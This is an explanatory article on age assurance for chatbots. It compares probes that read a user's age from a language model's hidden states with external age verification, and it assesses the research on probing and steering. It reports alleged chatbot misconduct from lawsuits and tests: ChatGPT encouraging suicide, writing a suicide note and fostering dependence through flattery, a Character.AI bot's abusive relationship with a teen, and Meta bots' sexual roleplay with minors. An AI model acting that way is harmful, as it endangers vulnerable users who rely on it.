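# Protecting children from chatbot harms: a model's internal age estimate compared with external age verification

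## Why would a chatbot need to know whether its user is a child?

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age group. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have mostly relied on the weakest method, in which the user types in an age and the company believes it. An operator can do better in two ways. It can read the estimate of the user's age that the language model forms internally as it processes a conversation, or it can ask for proof from outside the conversation, such as a face scan, an identity document or a signal from the phone. Both methods are meant to give children a safer version of the product while adults keep the ordinary one.

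Suppose a 15-year-old girl opened her account with a birth date that makes her 22. She asks the chatbot to play her boyfriend, and a week later she tells it that she has been hurting herself and that her mother must not find out.

Suppose the operator relies on the model's internal estimate of a user's age. A girl's messages contain clues, such as a chemistry test on Thursday or a mother who takes the phone away at ten. These clues change the numbers the model computes, and a small classifier turns those numbers into a score for "under 18". If the score is high enough, the operator's software can refuse a roleplay, change how the model writes, or move her to a stricter version. She doesn't have to show a document, and the operator can update the score with every message. But the estimate is based only on the conversation, and if her first message just asks the chatbot to pretend to be her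 boyfriend, a 30-year-old woman could have written the same thing.

An external check would work on that bare request as well as on any other, because it doesn't depend on what she writes. A genuine identity document would establish her date of birth. A face scan would give an estimate with a margin of error, and her phone would pass on whatever age bracket is set in its account. But in her second message she discloses self-harm, and she needs a good answer at once, not a demand for identification. An external check helps with that message only if it was done earlier.

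For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment from October 2026, testers opened accounts as 19-year-olds and then told the chatbot that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teen version over many days of repeated testing, although OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) had announced a system that estimates age from account and behaviour signals. ChatGPT also didn't ask any tester for proof of age. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies. OpenAI disputed the assessment, but the specific objection in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) was that much of the testing may have ended before parental controls became active, and this objection doesn't apply to the accounts opened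 with an adult's age.

### The harms behind the demand

The pressure for age checks comes mainly from fears about sexual content, self-harm and emotional dependence. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. The main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe it in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI deceived parents and others by claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, and that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to build dependency. A secondary charge, which bears more directly on age, is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out whether its users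 were children.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the incidents in the suits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its teen version. The states answer that the current version is not clearly less dangerous.

The alleged harms include the deaths of two teenagers. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), part of a separate suit from June, draws on an earlier case over his death. It alleges that the chatbot never refused to take part in these conversations, wrote a suicide note for him, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. Sewell Setzer III was 14. His mother sued Character.AI,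 another chatbot maker, in 2024, alleging that its chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide, Global News reported.

Knowing the user's age would have prevented such harm only if the operator had a safer version of the chatbot to switch to. Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (April 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to minors. Meta's spokesman said sexual content made up less than 0.02 percent of what its chatbots sent to users under 18 over 30 days. Whatever the true rate, Meta already had those users' ages on file. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a similar gap on accounts that gave a teenager's age from the start. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay on these accounts, but it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that child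 psychiatrists had judged in advance to be necessary.

Young users may still need different treatment. ABC News reported that child development experts consider teenagers particularly vulnerable to unhealthy attachments to chatbots because their brains are still developing. In a Common Sense Media survey, more than one in three children who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and one in six of those who had used chatbots had seen inappropriate material.

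### Terms

The simplest form of age assurance is *self-declaration*, in which the user states an age. It costs almost nothing, but users can easily lie. *Age verification* checks a user's age against a trusted record, such as an identity document or a credential from a bank or a state. *Age estimation* uses a physical trait, usually the face. *Age prediction* infers an age group from what a user writes, says or does on a service.

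Florida's attorney general complained in June 2026 that the free version of ChatGPT had no gatekeeping or age verification. OpenAI had by then been rolling out age prediction for months. Because prediction doesn't require proof of age, Florida could be right that nobody had to prove their age to get access, and OpenAI could still say that it was sorting users by age once they started using ChatGPT.

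Age prediction covers three techniques. The first uses account behaviour, such as how old the account is or what hours its owner is active. The second uses a separate program to estimate the user's age group from the text of the conversation. The third estimates age from the chatbot model's own hidden states. OpenAI has publicly described using account and behaviour signals. As far as public descriptions show, estimating age from hidden states is still a research method.

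A *hidden state* is a list of numbers. A language model cuts text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes such a list, often thousands of numbers long, for each piece. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property of interest from the list. For a hidden state *h*, a probe for "under 18" computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and the function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Researchers find *w* and *b* by training on conversations that already have an age label. The *internal age estimate* is the age group the probe then predicts from a new conversation. The model computes its hidden states from the conversation and any saved notes or instructions that the operator adds, so a probe can use that text more or less well but has no other source of facts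 about the user.

An operator with such an estimate can act on it in two ways. *Steering* changes the hidden states while the model writes, by adding a direction to them or removing one:

h′ = h + αv

The direction *v* might separate answers to teenagers from answers to adults, and α sets the strength of the steering. With *gating*, the operator's software responds when the age score crosses a threshold, for example by turning a restriction on or off, switching to a different model or requesting proof of age. The hidden states don't change. Gating works with an age score from any source, while steering requires access to the model's internals.

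Every method makes two kinds of error. A *missed minor* is a person under 18 whom the system treats as an adult, and a *misflagged adult* is an adult whom it treats as a minor. With a given score, an operator who lowers the threshold for treating a user as a minor will miss fewer minors but deny more adults access to things they are entitled to.

How many minors and how many adults a system flags depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of a service's users who are minors. Suppose a service has a million users and restricts anyone its system flags as a minor. The system flags 90 percent of minors and, wrongly, 10 percent of adults. If one user in ten is a minor, it flags 90,000 minors and 90,000 adults, so half of the people restricted are adults. If one user in fifty is a minor, it flags 18,000 minors and 98,000 adults, so more than four in five of the people restricted are adults,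 even though the system's error rates are the same.

Surveys of children do not show what share of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users worldwide are under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 67 percent of American 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI chatbots and that 40 percent mention ChatGPT, but both figures are shares of children, not of ChatGPT users.

### Why 13 and 18?

The two ages that matter most in American debates, 13 and 18, come from law and serve different purposes. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal statute, requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. ChatGPT's terms also set 13 as the minimum age. Eighteen is the usual cutoff for restrictions on what a chatbot may say or do. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes one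 such law. Legislators can also choose another age, as California did when it picked 16 for its ban on addictive features in social media.

A person's writing does not change on any of these birthdays. A girl writes the same way on the morning she turns 18 as she did the night before. Vulnerability does not follow these age limits either. Earlier research by Common Sense Media, cited by Global News, found that 13- and 14-year-olds are significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. Yet OpenAI's teen version covers everyone from 13 to 17, and a user who has just turned 18 counts as an adult.

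Identity documents have an advantage because they state a birth date, which is what legal age limits depend on. Faces and writing change gradually with age, so any method that relies on them will tend to make its mistakes near the cutoff at 18, taking some 17-year-olds for adults and some 19-year-olds for minors. The cutoff at 13 is a separate problem, because a classifier that can tell teenagers from adults may be unable to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. Younger children do use AI chatbots, including 20 percent of preteens and 9 percent of children aged 8 or 9 in research cited by Florida's attorney general.

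### Protecting everyone

An alternative to both approaches is to give every user the protections meant for minors, without asking anyone's age. The chatbot would refuse romantic roleplay with a 15-year-old and reply carefully if she mentioned self-harm, even if she claimed to be an adult. Nobody would have to scan their face, and the operator would have no reason to estimate anyone's age.

Giving every user the protections meant for children would restrict adults too. When OpenAI judges that an account may belong to a minor, it reduces exposure to graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards. These limits could affect a novelist writing a war scene, or the many adults who want romantic fiction. OpenAI says it predicts age so that it can treat adults like adults.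 But it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of a user's age, so some adults may still face these limits.

The case for applying the same rules to adults and children depends on the harm. It looks strong for self-harm, because it is hard to think of an adult who is better off with a chatbot that helps to plan a suicide, and the eight states allege harm to adults as well as children. It is much weaker for sexual content, because adults may lawfully want what a child should not get. Emotional dependence is somewhere in between. From 1 January 2027, New York will forbid companion chatbots from suggesting to users under 18 that the chatbots have emotions or a real relationship with them. Some adults would be better off under the same rule, but others seek out companion chatbots for that illusion. An age check helps only with requests where an adult and a child should get different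 answers, which are fewer than the lawsuits might suggest, and that benefit has to justify the check's errors and intrusions.

Some protections can apply only to children. Alerting a parent makes sense only when the user is a child who has one, and the duty to obtain a parent's consent before collecting data applies only to children under 13. An operator that gave every user the same cautious chatbot would still need to identify which accounts belong to children.

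## How is a user's age read from a model's hidden states, and does the reading show what the model knows?

An operator could try to identify children among its users without asking for proof of age by training a probe on the model's hidden states. In the best-known attempt to read age this way, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues built a chat interface that displayed their probes' estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They wanted to let users see and correct how the model represented them, not to protect children.

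The researchers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-source chat model with 13 billion parameters. It is far weaker than the models operators run in late 2026, so the reported accuracy is only of historical interest. The method still matters because later researchers have reused parts of it and because the main objection to the result applies to any probe trained on similar data.

### Training the probes

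A probe is trained on conversations labeled with the user's age. Chen and colleagues generated theirs by having GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat (the model being probed) play users of a given age. This produced 4,000 conversations, split evenly among four groups: child, adolescent, adult and older adult.

The researchers added an unfinished sentence, "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation. A language model writes by predicting the next piece of text from the hidden state at the most recent piece. An age would be a sensible continuation of this sentence, so the hidden state at its end should contain whatever the model has inferred about the user's age. The user never has to see the sentence, because software can add it to a copy of the conversation, read the hidden state and delete the copy.

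In LLaMa2Chat-13B the hidden state at each layer is a list of 5,120 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained one probe for each age group, and each probe had the form

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

This is the probe formula from the previous section without the constant. *x* is the hidden state, θ is the list of 5,120 weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The brackets mean that the probe multiplies each number in *x* by the matching weight and adds up the results. During training, an algorithm adjusts the probe's weights until conversations from the probe's own group score close to 1 and conversations from the other three groups score close to 0. Training doesn't change the chatbot's own weights.

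A toy version with three numbers instead of 5,120 shows the arithmetic. Suppose a conversation produces the hidden state x = (2, −1, 0.5), and training has produced these four lists of weights:

| Probe | θ | ⟨x, θ⟩ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | (0.5, 1, −1) | 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Adolescent | (1, −0.5, 1) | 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 | 0.95 |
| Adult | (−1, 0.5, 0.5) | −2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −2.25 | 0.10 |
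| Older adult | (−1, 1, −1) | −2 − 1 − 0.5 = −3.5 | 0.03 |

The adolescent probe gives the highest score, so the internal age estimate is "adolescent". The four scores add up to more than 1 because each probe is a separate yes-or-no classifier. Mistaking a child for an adolescent, or the reverse, affects the cutoff at 13 but not the one at 18, so an operator that only wants to know whether the user is under 18 can merge the two groups.

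The score of 0.95 also doesn't mean the user is 95 percent likely to be an adolescent. Half the users in the training data were minors, and on a service with a smaller share of minors, a user with the same score would be less likely to be one.

The probes picked the right age group in 98 percent of the conversations that Chen and colleagues had kept out of training, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A second set of probes, trained without the added sentence and used for steering, reached 96 percent.

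### Role-played users

None of the 4,000 conversations involved a real child. A language model playing a ten-year-old writes what it associates with ten-year-olds, which may be homework, dinosaurs and exclamation marks, but real ten-year-olds also ask questions that anybody might ask. Role-play also narrows the range of styles. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how language models represent demographic groups, cites evidence that simulated users are "overly agreeable" and "stylistically uniform". Adolescents are easier to identify with a probe when all those in its data write alike.

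Chen and colleagues checked the labels by having GPT-4 guess the age group from the text. It agreed with 88 percent of the age labels, and most of the disagreements were between child and adolescent. A simple probe on a weaker model matched the labels better than GPT-4 did. Unlike GPT-4, the probe had been trained on thousands of examples from the same two generators. It could learn to tell GPT-3.5's imitation of a child from its imitation of a teenager, even where the difference has little to do with real children.

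The 2024 work included some real conversations, in which 19 people tried the interface. The readings became more accurate as the conversations went on. After six turns, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. That is well below the scores on synthetic conversations, although an average over three attributes doesn't show the accuracy for age alone. None of the 19 people was a minor, so the study couldn't measure how often the probes would fail to identify one.

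### How much of the score comes from the words alone?

In October 2026 an independent researcher published a more direct test. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tried to predict the same labels without using a language model at all. Garg's classifier counts single words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of two to four characters, and gives less weight to those that turn up in most conversations. It has no prior knowledge of English or of children. It only learns which counts go with which label. For age it did as well as the published probes:

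| Conversations given to the word-count classifier | Accuracy for age | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From both generators | 0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |
| From both generators, user's messages only | 0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |
| From GPT-3.5 only | 0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |
| From LLaMa2Chat only | 0.93 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's, tested on LLaMa2Chat's | 0.88 | 0.86–0.90 |

The classifier needed only the role-played user's messages, so the clues to age are in those messages rather than in the chatbot's replies. In the last row, which matters most for an operator, the conversations came from a model that the classifier hadn't trained on. Accuracy fell by ten points, so part of what the classifier had learned was GPT-3.5's style. Its accuracy was still 0.88, far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the two models also share much of their wording for each age group. That shared wording could reflect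 how real children write or just a common stereotype of them.

Garg's wider argument is that a probe score means little without two reference points. The *floor* is the score that simple features of the input already give, here the counts of words and characters. The *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could get from the whole input. The distance between them is the *headroom*, and a probe has to score within it to show that the model has computed something beyond the simple features:

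share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Llama 2's representation of geography leaves plenty of headroom between the floor and the ceiling. Earlier researchers trained probes to read the coordinates of places around the world from the model's hidden states as it processed their names. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the spelling of the names alone gives a floor of 0.61, since some spellings are typical of some regions. The probe on the largest model scores 0.91. With a ceiling of 1, it recovers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77 percent of the headroom. Spelling can't account for most of that gain, so it is reasonable to conclude the model has learned where places are.

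For age the floor is 0.98, which leaves a headroom of 0.02. In a test set of 800 conversations, a fifth of the 4,000, that is about 16 conversations. Garg calculates that the published reading probe recovers 11 percent of the headroom, but different results on a handful of conversations would change that figure completely. Comparing the probes' scores with the floor directly is more informative. The reading probe's 0.98 is within the floor's margin of error, and the steering probes' 0.96 is below the floor.

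The role-players wrote the conversations to reveal an age, so almost any method of reading the age from them would succeed. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that has worked out the user's age from one that merely retains the wording, and the result doesn't rule out an internal age estimate in LLaMa2Chat, as Garg also points out. To tell the two apart, researchers would need conversations in which the wording reveals the age less easily.

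One such experiment would be easy to run. When Garg's classifier is trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's, the headroom above its score grows to 0.12, but Garg gives no probe score for this split. If a probe trained on the same conversations scored 0.97, hidden states would carry information about age that still holds when a different model writes the conversations. If it scored 0.88, the same as the classifier, the argument for an internal user model would be no stronger than before. Garg's analysis of another set of probes shows that a large gap between probe and classifier is possible. Probes trained to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier using only the wording did no better than chance.

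### Newer models and real users

Later work has moved away from the 2024 data by controlling what the user reveals or by using real people. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) took the first approach in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They objected that a user's age comes through in the 2024 conversations mostly in the generating model's stereotypes, so one cannot separate the effect of a stereotype from that of a stated fact. They therefore built the user's messages from templates. Some users stated their age when they introduced themselves, for example that they were 16, and others gave no age. The users then asked for advice over six rounds, for example about food or hobbies.

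They used the introductions to train probes for three open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and reused the 2024 sentence about the user's age. They also added a "no information" group, which the 2024 probes lacked. This helps operators because a probe limited to child, adolescent, adult and older adult will assign one of those groups even to a user who has revealed nothing.

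On the introductions, the probes reached 100 percent accuracy by the middle layers of every model. After six rounds of neutral conversation, the probe on Llama still identified the stated age group more than 90 percent of the time, while accuracy on OLMo had fallen to 67 percent. If a girl says in her first message that she is 15, a probe applied only to the latest hidden state could later fail to detect her age group. An operator could avoid this by storing earlier scores.

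Finding a stated age is the easy part, though, and a search for phrases like "I am 15" would work about as well. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age of 13 but the accounts didn't switch, so the problem there wasn't finding the age.

Inferring an age that the user hasn't stated is harder. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotyped topics alone shifted the models' internal representation of the user, most of all for gender and race. The hobbies they treated as typical of adolescents included going to the mall. An age reading that responds to such clues will flag some adults as minors because of their hobbies and miss some minors, such as a 15-year-old who likes gardening.

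Other work supports the idea that chatbots represent their users internally. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a workshop paper that followed up the 2024 study, Chen, Wu and colleagues reported directions in the hidden states of several open-weight chatbots that correspond to guesses about the user. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) describes similar representations of gender, race and class, found with probes trained on 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users stated these facts outright. The study did not cover age.

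The most discouraging results come from conversations with real people. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of conversations whose participants reported their own age and other characteristics. One has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other has 26,521 conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States. The researchers trained probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and measured them by macro F1. This score combines the share of a group's members that a probe finds with the share of its picks that are correct, and it gives small groups the same weight as large ones.

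With all the groups in the data, the best probes for any characteristic scored only about 0.4. The researchers also tested the probes on an easier task with two groups of equal size, where guessing scores about 0.5. For age in the first collection, the groups were 18 to 24 and 55 or over. The best scores on these two-group tasks were still only around 0.7, and the highest were for English proficiency rather than age. If probes have difficulty separating people aged 18 to 24 from people aged 55 or over, there is little reason to expect them to separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

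Asking a model directly didn't help. The researchers had Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, guess the participants' ages from the first collection, and it did slightly worse than a program that always picks the most common age group. Kimi K2.6 never chose the group aged 55 or over.

These conversations may make the task look harder than it would be on a live service. The participants were paid, and three quarters of the conversations in the second collection began with a message from a fixed list, such as a request for directions to the Uffizi Gallery in Florence. People reveal less about themselves that way than when they tell a chatbot about a fight with their mother. Each reading also came from a single conversation, while an operator may have months of them. A ten-year-old may stand out from adults much more than one adult age group does from another, but these data can't be used to test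 that because everyone in the age groups was at least 18.

In the same study, younger participants talked more about looking for a job, and the topic of a conversation predicted the models' later advice much better than the user's age or gender did. A probe trained on such data could learn to detect talk of job hunting instead of age. It would then score well on similar users but label a 50-year-old looking for work after a recent layoff as young.

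Unless the operator adds something about the user, the same words produce the same hidden state whoever sends them, so even a better probe cannot distinguish a child from an adult who sends the same message. The request for a roleplay boyfriend in the previous section is an example. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of how safely language models answer children, includes questions with no sign that a child is asking, because many of the child-relevant questions found during data collection gave no such sign. The ceiling of 1 that Garg assumed for want of a better figure is therefore too high for real conversations.

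Models respond to clues about a user's age, at least in their answers. In the same test, hints that the user was a child made every model's answers safer, but the smaller Llama models improved only a little, while DeepSeek, Gemini and the larger Qwen and Gemma models improved more. Telling the model outright that the user was between 7 and 11 worked more reliably. Newer and larger models may well therefore have a better internal estimate of age than the small ones in the probe studies, though none of the probe studies described here measured that estimate for real minors.

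### What could a probe add?

A probe has no source of facts beyond the text, so it can only be better than a text classifier in practical ways, most obviously by needing little extra computation. Four probes on a model the size of LLaMa2Chat-13B need 20,480 multiplications for a reading. The model needs roughly 13 billion for each token (a word or part of a word), so the probes add less than one part in 600,000 to the work of processing one token. If the operator uses the added sentence, the model also has to process eight more words, but this is still little work compared with a long reply, so the operator can compute a new score after every message.

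Garg's word-count classifier also takes very little compute, and it can run just as often as a probe. A probe saves substantial compute only when compared with a large text classifier, which may be a second language model that has to read the whole conversation. Text classifiers also work with any chatbot, while a probe has to be retrained whenever the operator replaces the model. Training a probe also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model usually can't do it.

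The probe may be able to use what the chatbot has already learned about the world. Suppose a user writes that her mocks start on Monday. In Britain, mocks are practice exams that pupils sit at school, mostly between 15 and 18. The word may not appear in the few thousand conversations used to train a word counter, but it appears many times in a large language model's training data, and the model's hidden state may reflect what the word implies about her age. If so, a probe could need far fewer labelled conversations, which matters when the labels have to come from children.

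Whether it works that way is testable. The method, which researchers call conditional probing, is to train one classifier on the text features alone and another on the text features together with the hidden state, and then compare them on new users:

gain = accuracy(text + hidden state) − accuracy(text)

A gain near zero means that the hidden state adds nothing to those text features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for predicting whether a model's answer will be correct. It scores each classifier by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For answers that the model had begun but not yet stated, simple surface features scored 0.515, weighted word counts (much like Garg's classifier) scored 0.641, and a probe on the hidden states scored 0.758. A fine-tuned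 language model that read the same text was harder to beat than the two simpler text classifiers, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every classifier that used the visible text.

The meaning of a probe's gain depends on the method it is compared with. If a probe for age beats word counts but only equals a fine-tuned text classifier, the chatbot's hidden states contain some information that word counts miss. An operator might still prefer the probe to the classifier because it costs less to run. But the result would not show that the hidden states reveal something about a child that a careful reader of the conversation would overlook.

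For child safety, the comparison would need real conversations from people whose ages have been verified, including many users between 16 and 19 and some on either side of 13. Each person's conversations would all have to go into either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a probe could score well by identifying individuals instead of estimating their ages. The researchers would also have to report how many minors the probe misses at a fixed rate of adults wrongly flagged as minors, because on a service where nearly everyone is an adult, overall accuracy can be high even if the probe misses many minors.

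An accurate age estimate would be enough for gating, even if the chatbot never uses the estimate when it writes. Steering also requires a location in the model where an intervention changes its answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* compared 1,089 locations inside a language model with survey data on how the opinions of real demographic groups differ. The locations that best matched the real differences were not the ones where an intervention had its clearest effect on the model's answers. If the same is true of age, the best location for reading a user's age may not be a good one for changing how the model treats her.

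## What happens when the model is steered or gated on its age estimate?

An internal age estimate protects no one unless the operator acts on it. Chen and colleagues changed the chatbot's answers using their *control probes*, which read age slightly less accurately than their reading probes but steered the answers better.

A control probe reads the hidden state at the end of the user's own last message, just before the model answers, instead of at the end of the added sentence. The researchers suspect control probes steer better because they were trained on hidden states that the model was using for many different requests, not just for naming an age.

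The steering formula is the one given earlier, with the control probe's weights θ as the direction and *N* as the strength:

x′ = x + Nθ

Suppose a user's hidden state is (−1, 1, 0.5) and the adolescent probe's weights are (1, −0.5, 1). The weighted sum is −1, which gives a score of 0.27. With N = 2 the hidden state becomes (1, 0, 2.5), the sum rises to 3.5 and the score to 0.97. This works for any user, because

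⟨x + Nθ, θ⟩ = ⟨x, θ⟩ + N‖θ‖²

and the last term is always positive. A large enough *N* will make a pensioner look like an adolescent to the probe. Whether the chatbot then answers as it would answer an adolescent is something only an experiment can show.

Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on the user's age. LLaMa2Chat-13B answered each one twice, once steered towards "adolescent" and once towards "older adult" (over 64). They steered it by changing the hidden states at layers 20 to 29 of the model's 40, with a strength of N = 8, at every generation step. GPT-4 then matched the two answers to the two age groups. It matched all 30 pairs correctly when the researchers steered with control probes and 27 of 30 (0.90) when they used reading probes, compared with about 15 expected from guessing.

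The result shows that the direction affects the answers, but it provides little evidence about child safety. The test compared adolescents with people over 64, a much wider gap than the one between 17 and 19. GPT-4 also judged only how well an answer fitted an age group, not whether the adolescent's answer was safer. Suggesting a skate park to the adolescent and a garden centre to the older adult would count as a success.

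Steering meant to tailor an answer to the user can also change the facts in it. When the researchers steered the model towards a user of low socioeconomic status and asked about travel to Hawaii, it claimed that there were no direct flights, although it had suggested some before.

### Do models adapt to age without steering?

Models already change their answers when a conversation hints at the user's age. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They generated 50 dialogues for each of nine identities, including child and adolescent. Every user message in these dialogues hinted at the identity, for example by asking about playground games. They matched these dialogues with neutral ones on the same topics, and ended every dialogue with the same request for five films.

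Childlike hints shifted the recommendations in all five models. The researchers also measured how much the hints changed the hidden state *A* at the layers that mattered most for the answer:

s = ‖A(with hints) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

The larger this change, the more children's films the model recommended. Across the models, the correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

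The results for adolescents were much weaker. Only Llama-3-8B showed a clear correlation (0.58), and Phi-4 showed none (−0.04). In the other three models, the share of films associated with teenagers changed in too few dialogues for a meaningful correlation. This matters because a teen version of a chatbot is meant for 13- to 17-year-olds.

Even the result for children has a simpler possible explanation. A model given text about playground games may recommend a children's film just because it is continuing the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate topic continuation from a representation of the user. Garg raises a similar objection to the reading probes.

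They then tried to remove the influence of the hints by deleting a direction from the hidden state:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of *h* that lies along *v*, and larger values subtract more than that. The researchers tried it on three of the models, in dialogues that mixed hints about age with hints about race or gender. Of six tests on age, only one significantly reduced the share of age-typed films, by 2.4 percentage points on Mistral-7B, or about one film in every eight lists of five. Removing the gender direction from the same model cut gender-typed films by up to 16.9 points. A different age direction, taken from dialogues that stated the age outright, reduced age-typed films by 15.5 points in one test where the first had failed. An operator therefore can't look up a single "age direction", because the direction depends on the examples used to find it.

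A voice gives a model more evidence of the speaker's age than text does. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) played 521 questions in synthetic child and adult voices to eight speech models. They also gave the models descriptions of a playful style for children and an expert style for adults, and told them to use the one that fitted the speaker. When the models heard a question instead of reading a transcript, they moved towards the child style for everyone, which raised their success rate by an average of 61.1 points for child speakers and lowered it by 47.2 for adults.

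Two of them, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, classified voices as child or adult fairly well but still favoured the child style for both groups. Ambilduke and colleagues suggest that training for spoken conversation favours a friendly tone that happens to resemble the child style. An operator who tested such a model only on children would wrongly conclude that it adapts to them very well.

### Childlike answers and safe answers

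A direction learned by contrasting two groups of conversations captures whatever differs between the groups. If the children are role-played, that difference may be little more than a stereotype of how children write. The direction will include refusing romantic roleplay only if the chatbot refuses it more often for minors than for adults in the training examples. Steering towards "child" could therefore make the chatbot give a cheerful, simply worded version of an answer it shouldn't give at all.

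Models fail in much the same way even when the prompt states the user's age. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) added a line to each request saying that the user was a teen. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to 43 requests that plainly involved sex or substance use. But when the request was a general one for films or television series, 80 percent of its answers were unsuitable, often because they included titles rated for adults. The gap between the two kinds of request was 54 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 48 for Claude-Haiku-4.5.

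When a teen asked for "explicit" series instead of "engaging" ones, most of the models gave far fewer unsuitable answers, mainly because they refused more often. Gemini-3-Flash gave many more. In two open-weight models, the researchers swapped the hidden states for that one word between the two versions of a request. The swap changed the answers only when it was made in the early layers, where models mostly process the words themselves. For most of these models, then, protection depended heavily on alarming words in the request, even though the user's age was given. Making the model represent the user more strongly as a teenager may not fix that.

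An operator could instead steer the model towards refusal, but refusing is sometimes the wrong response. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, 83.8 percent of answers to questions about self-harm were refusals that lacked adequate guidance. A 15-year-old who tells a chatbot that she has been hurting herself needs a reply that keeps her talking and points her to help.

Steering is also unreliable in general. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. For several behaviours, steering pushed the model the wrong way on nearly half the questions. Some steering directions also worked less well after ordinary changes to the prompt. The models tested are old, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes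 steering as "not uniformly reliable".

Some steering failures are predictable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links success to how similar the directions from individual training examples are and how cleanly the two groups of examples separate. Role-played children and adults separate very cleanly, so an age direction may look more reliable in development than it is with real users. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a concept can be present in the hidden states and still be impossible to steer with a simple direction. Steering worked well for concepts that could be decoded from the hidden state with the model's own output layer, such as continents, and hardly at all for those that couldn't, such as odd and even numbers.

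Using the same steering strength, *N*, for every conversation is part of the problem. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) varied the strength with the model's hidden state. This worked better than a fixed strength in nearly every combination of 11 tasks and four models, but none of the tasks involved the user's age.

### Erasing age or acting on it

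Yan and colleagues wanted to stop models from tailoring answers to hints about a user's identity, because users can't see this happening or opt out of it. A woman who asks for film tips, for example, may not want the model to guess her gender and base its suggestions on that. But their technique could also remove adjustments that protect children, as they acknowledge in their discussion of ethics.

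In these experiments, whether race and gender could be erased while keeping age depended on the model. In dialogues with hints about both race and age, removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B reduced race-typed films by 13.0 points and age-typed films by 10.4. An operator who did this for fairness would also have removed much of the model's adjustment to age.

Ambilduke and colleagues propose that a model should tailor its answers to age or gender only when the user asks. They have evidence that doing so unasked is risky. When they told the speech models the speaker's age group in text, the models adapted better to children, but in a separate test of adult speakers they also made more stereotyped choices, by 20.1 points for elderly speakers and 9.2 for younger ones. However, the rule can't protect children, because a girl who wants the chatbot to play her boyfriend won't ask it to treat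 her as a minor.

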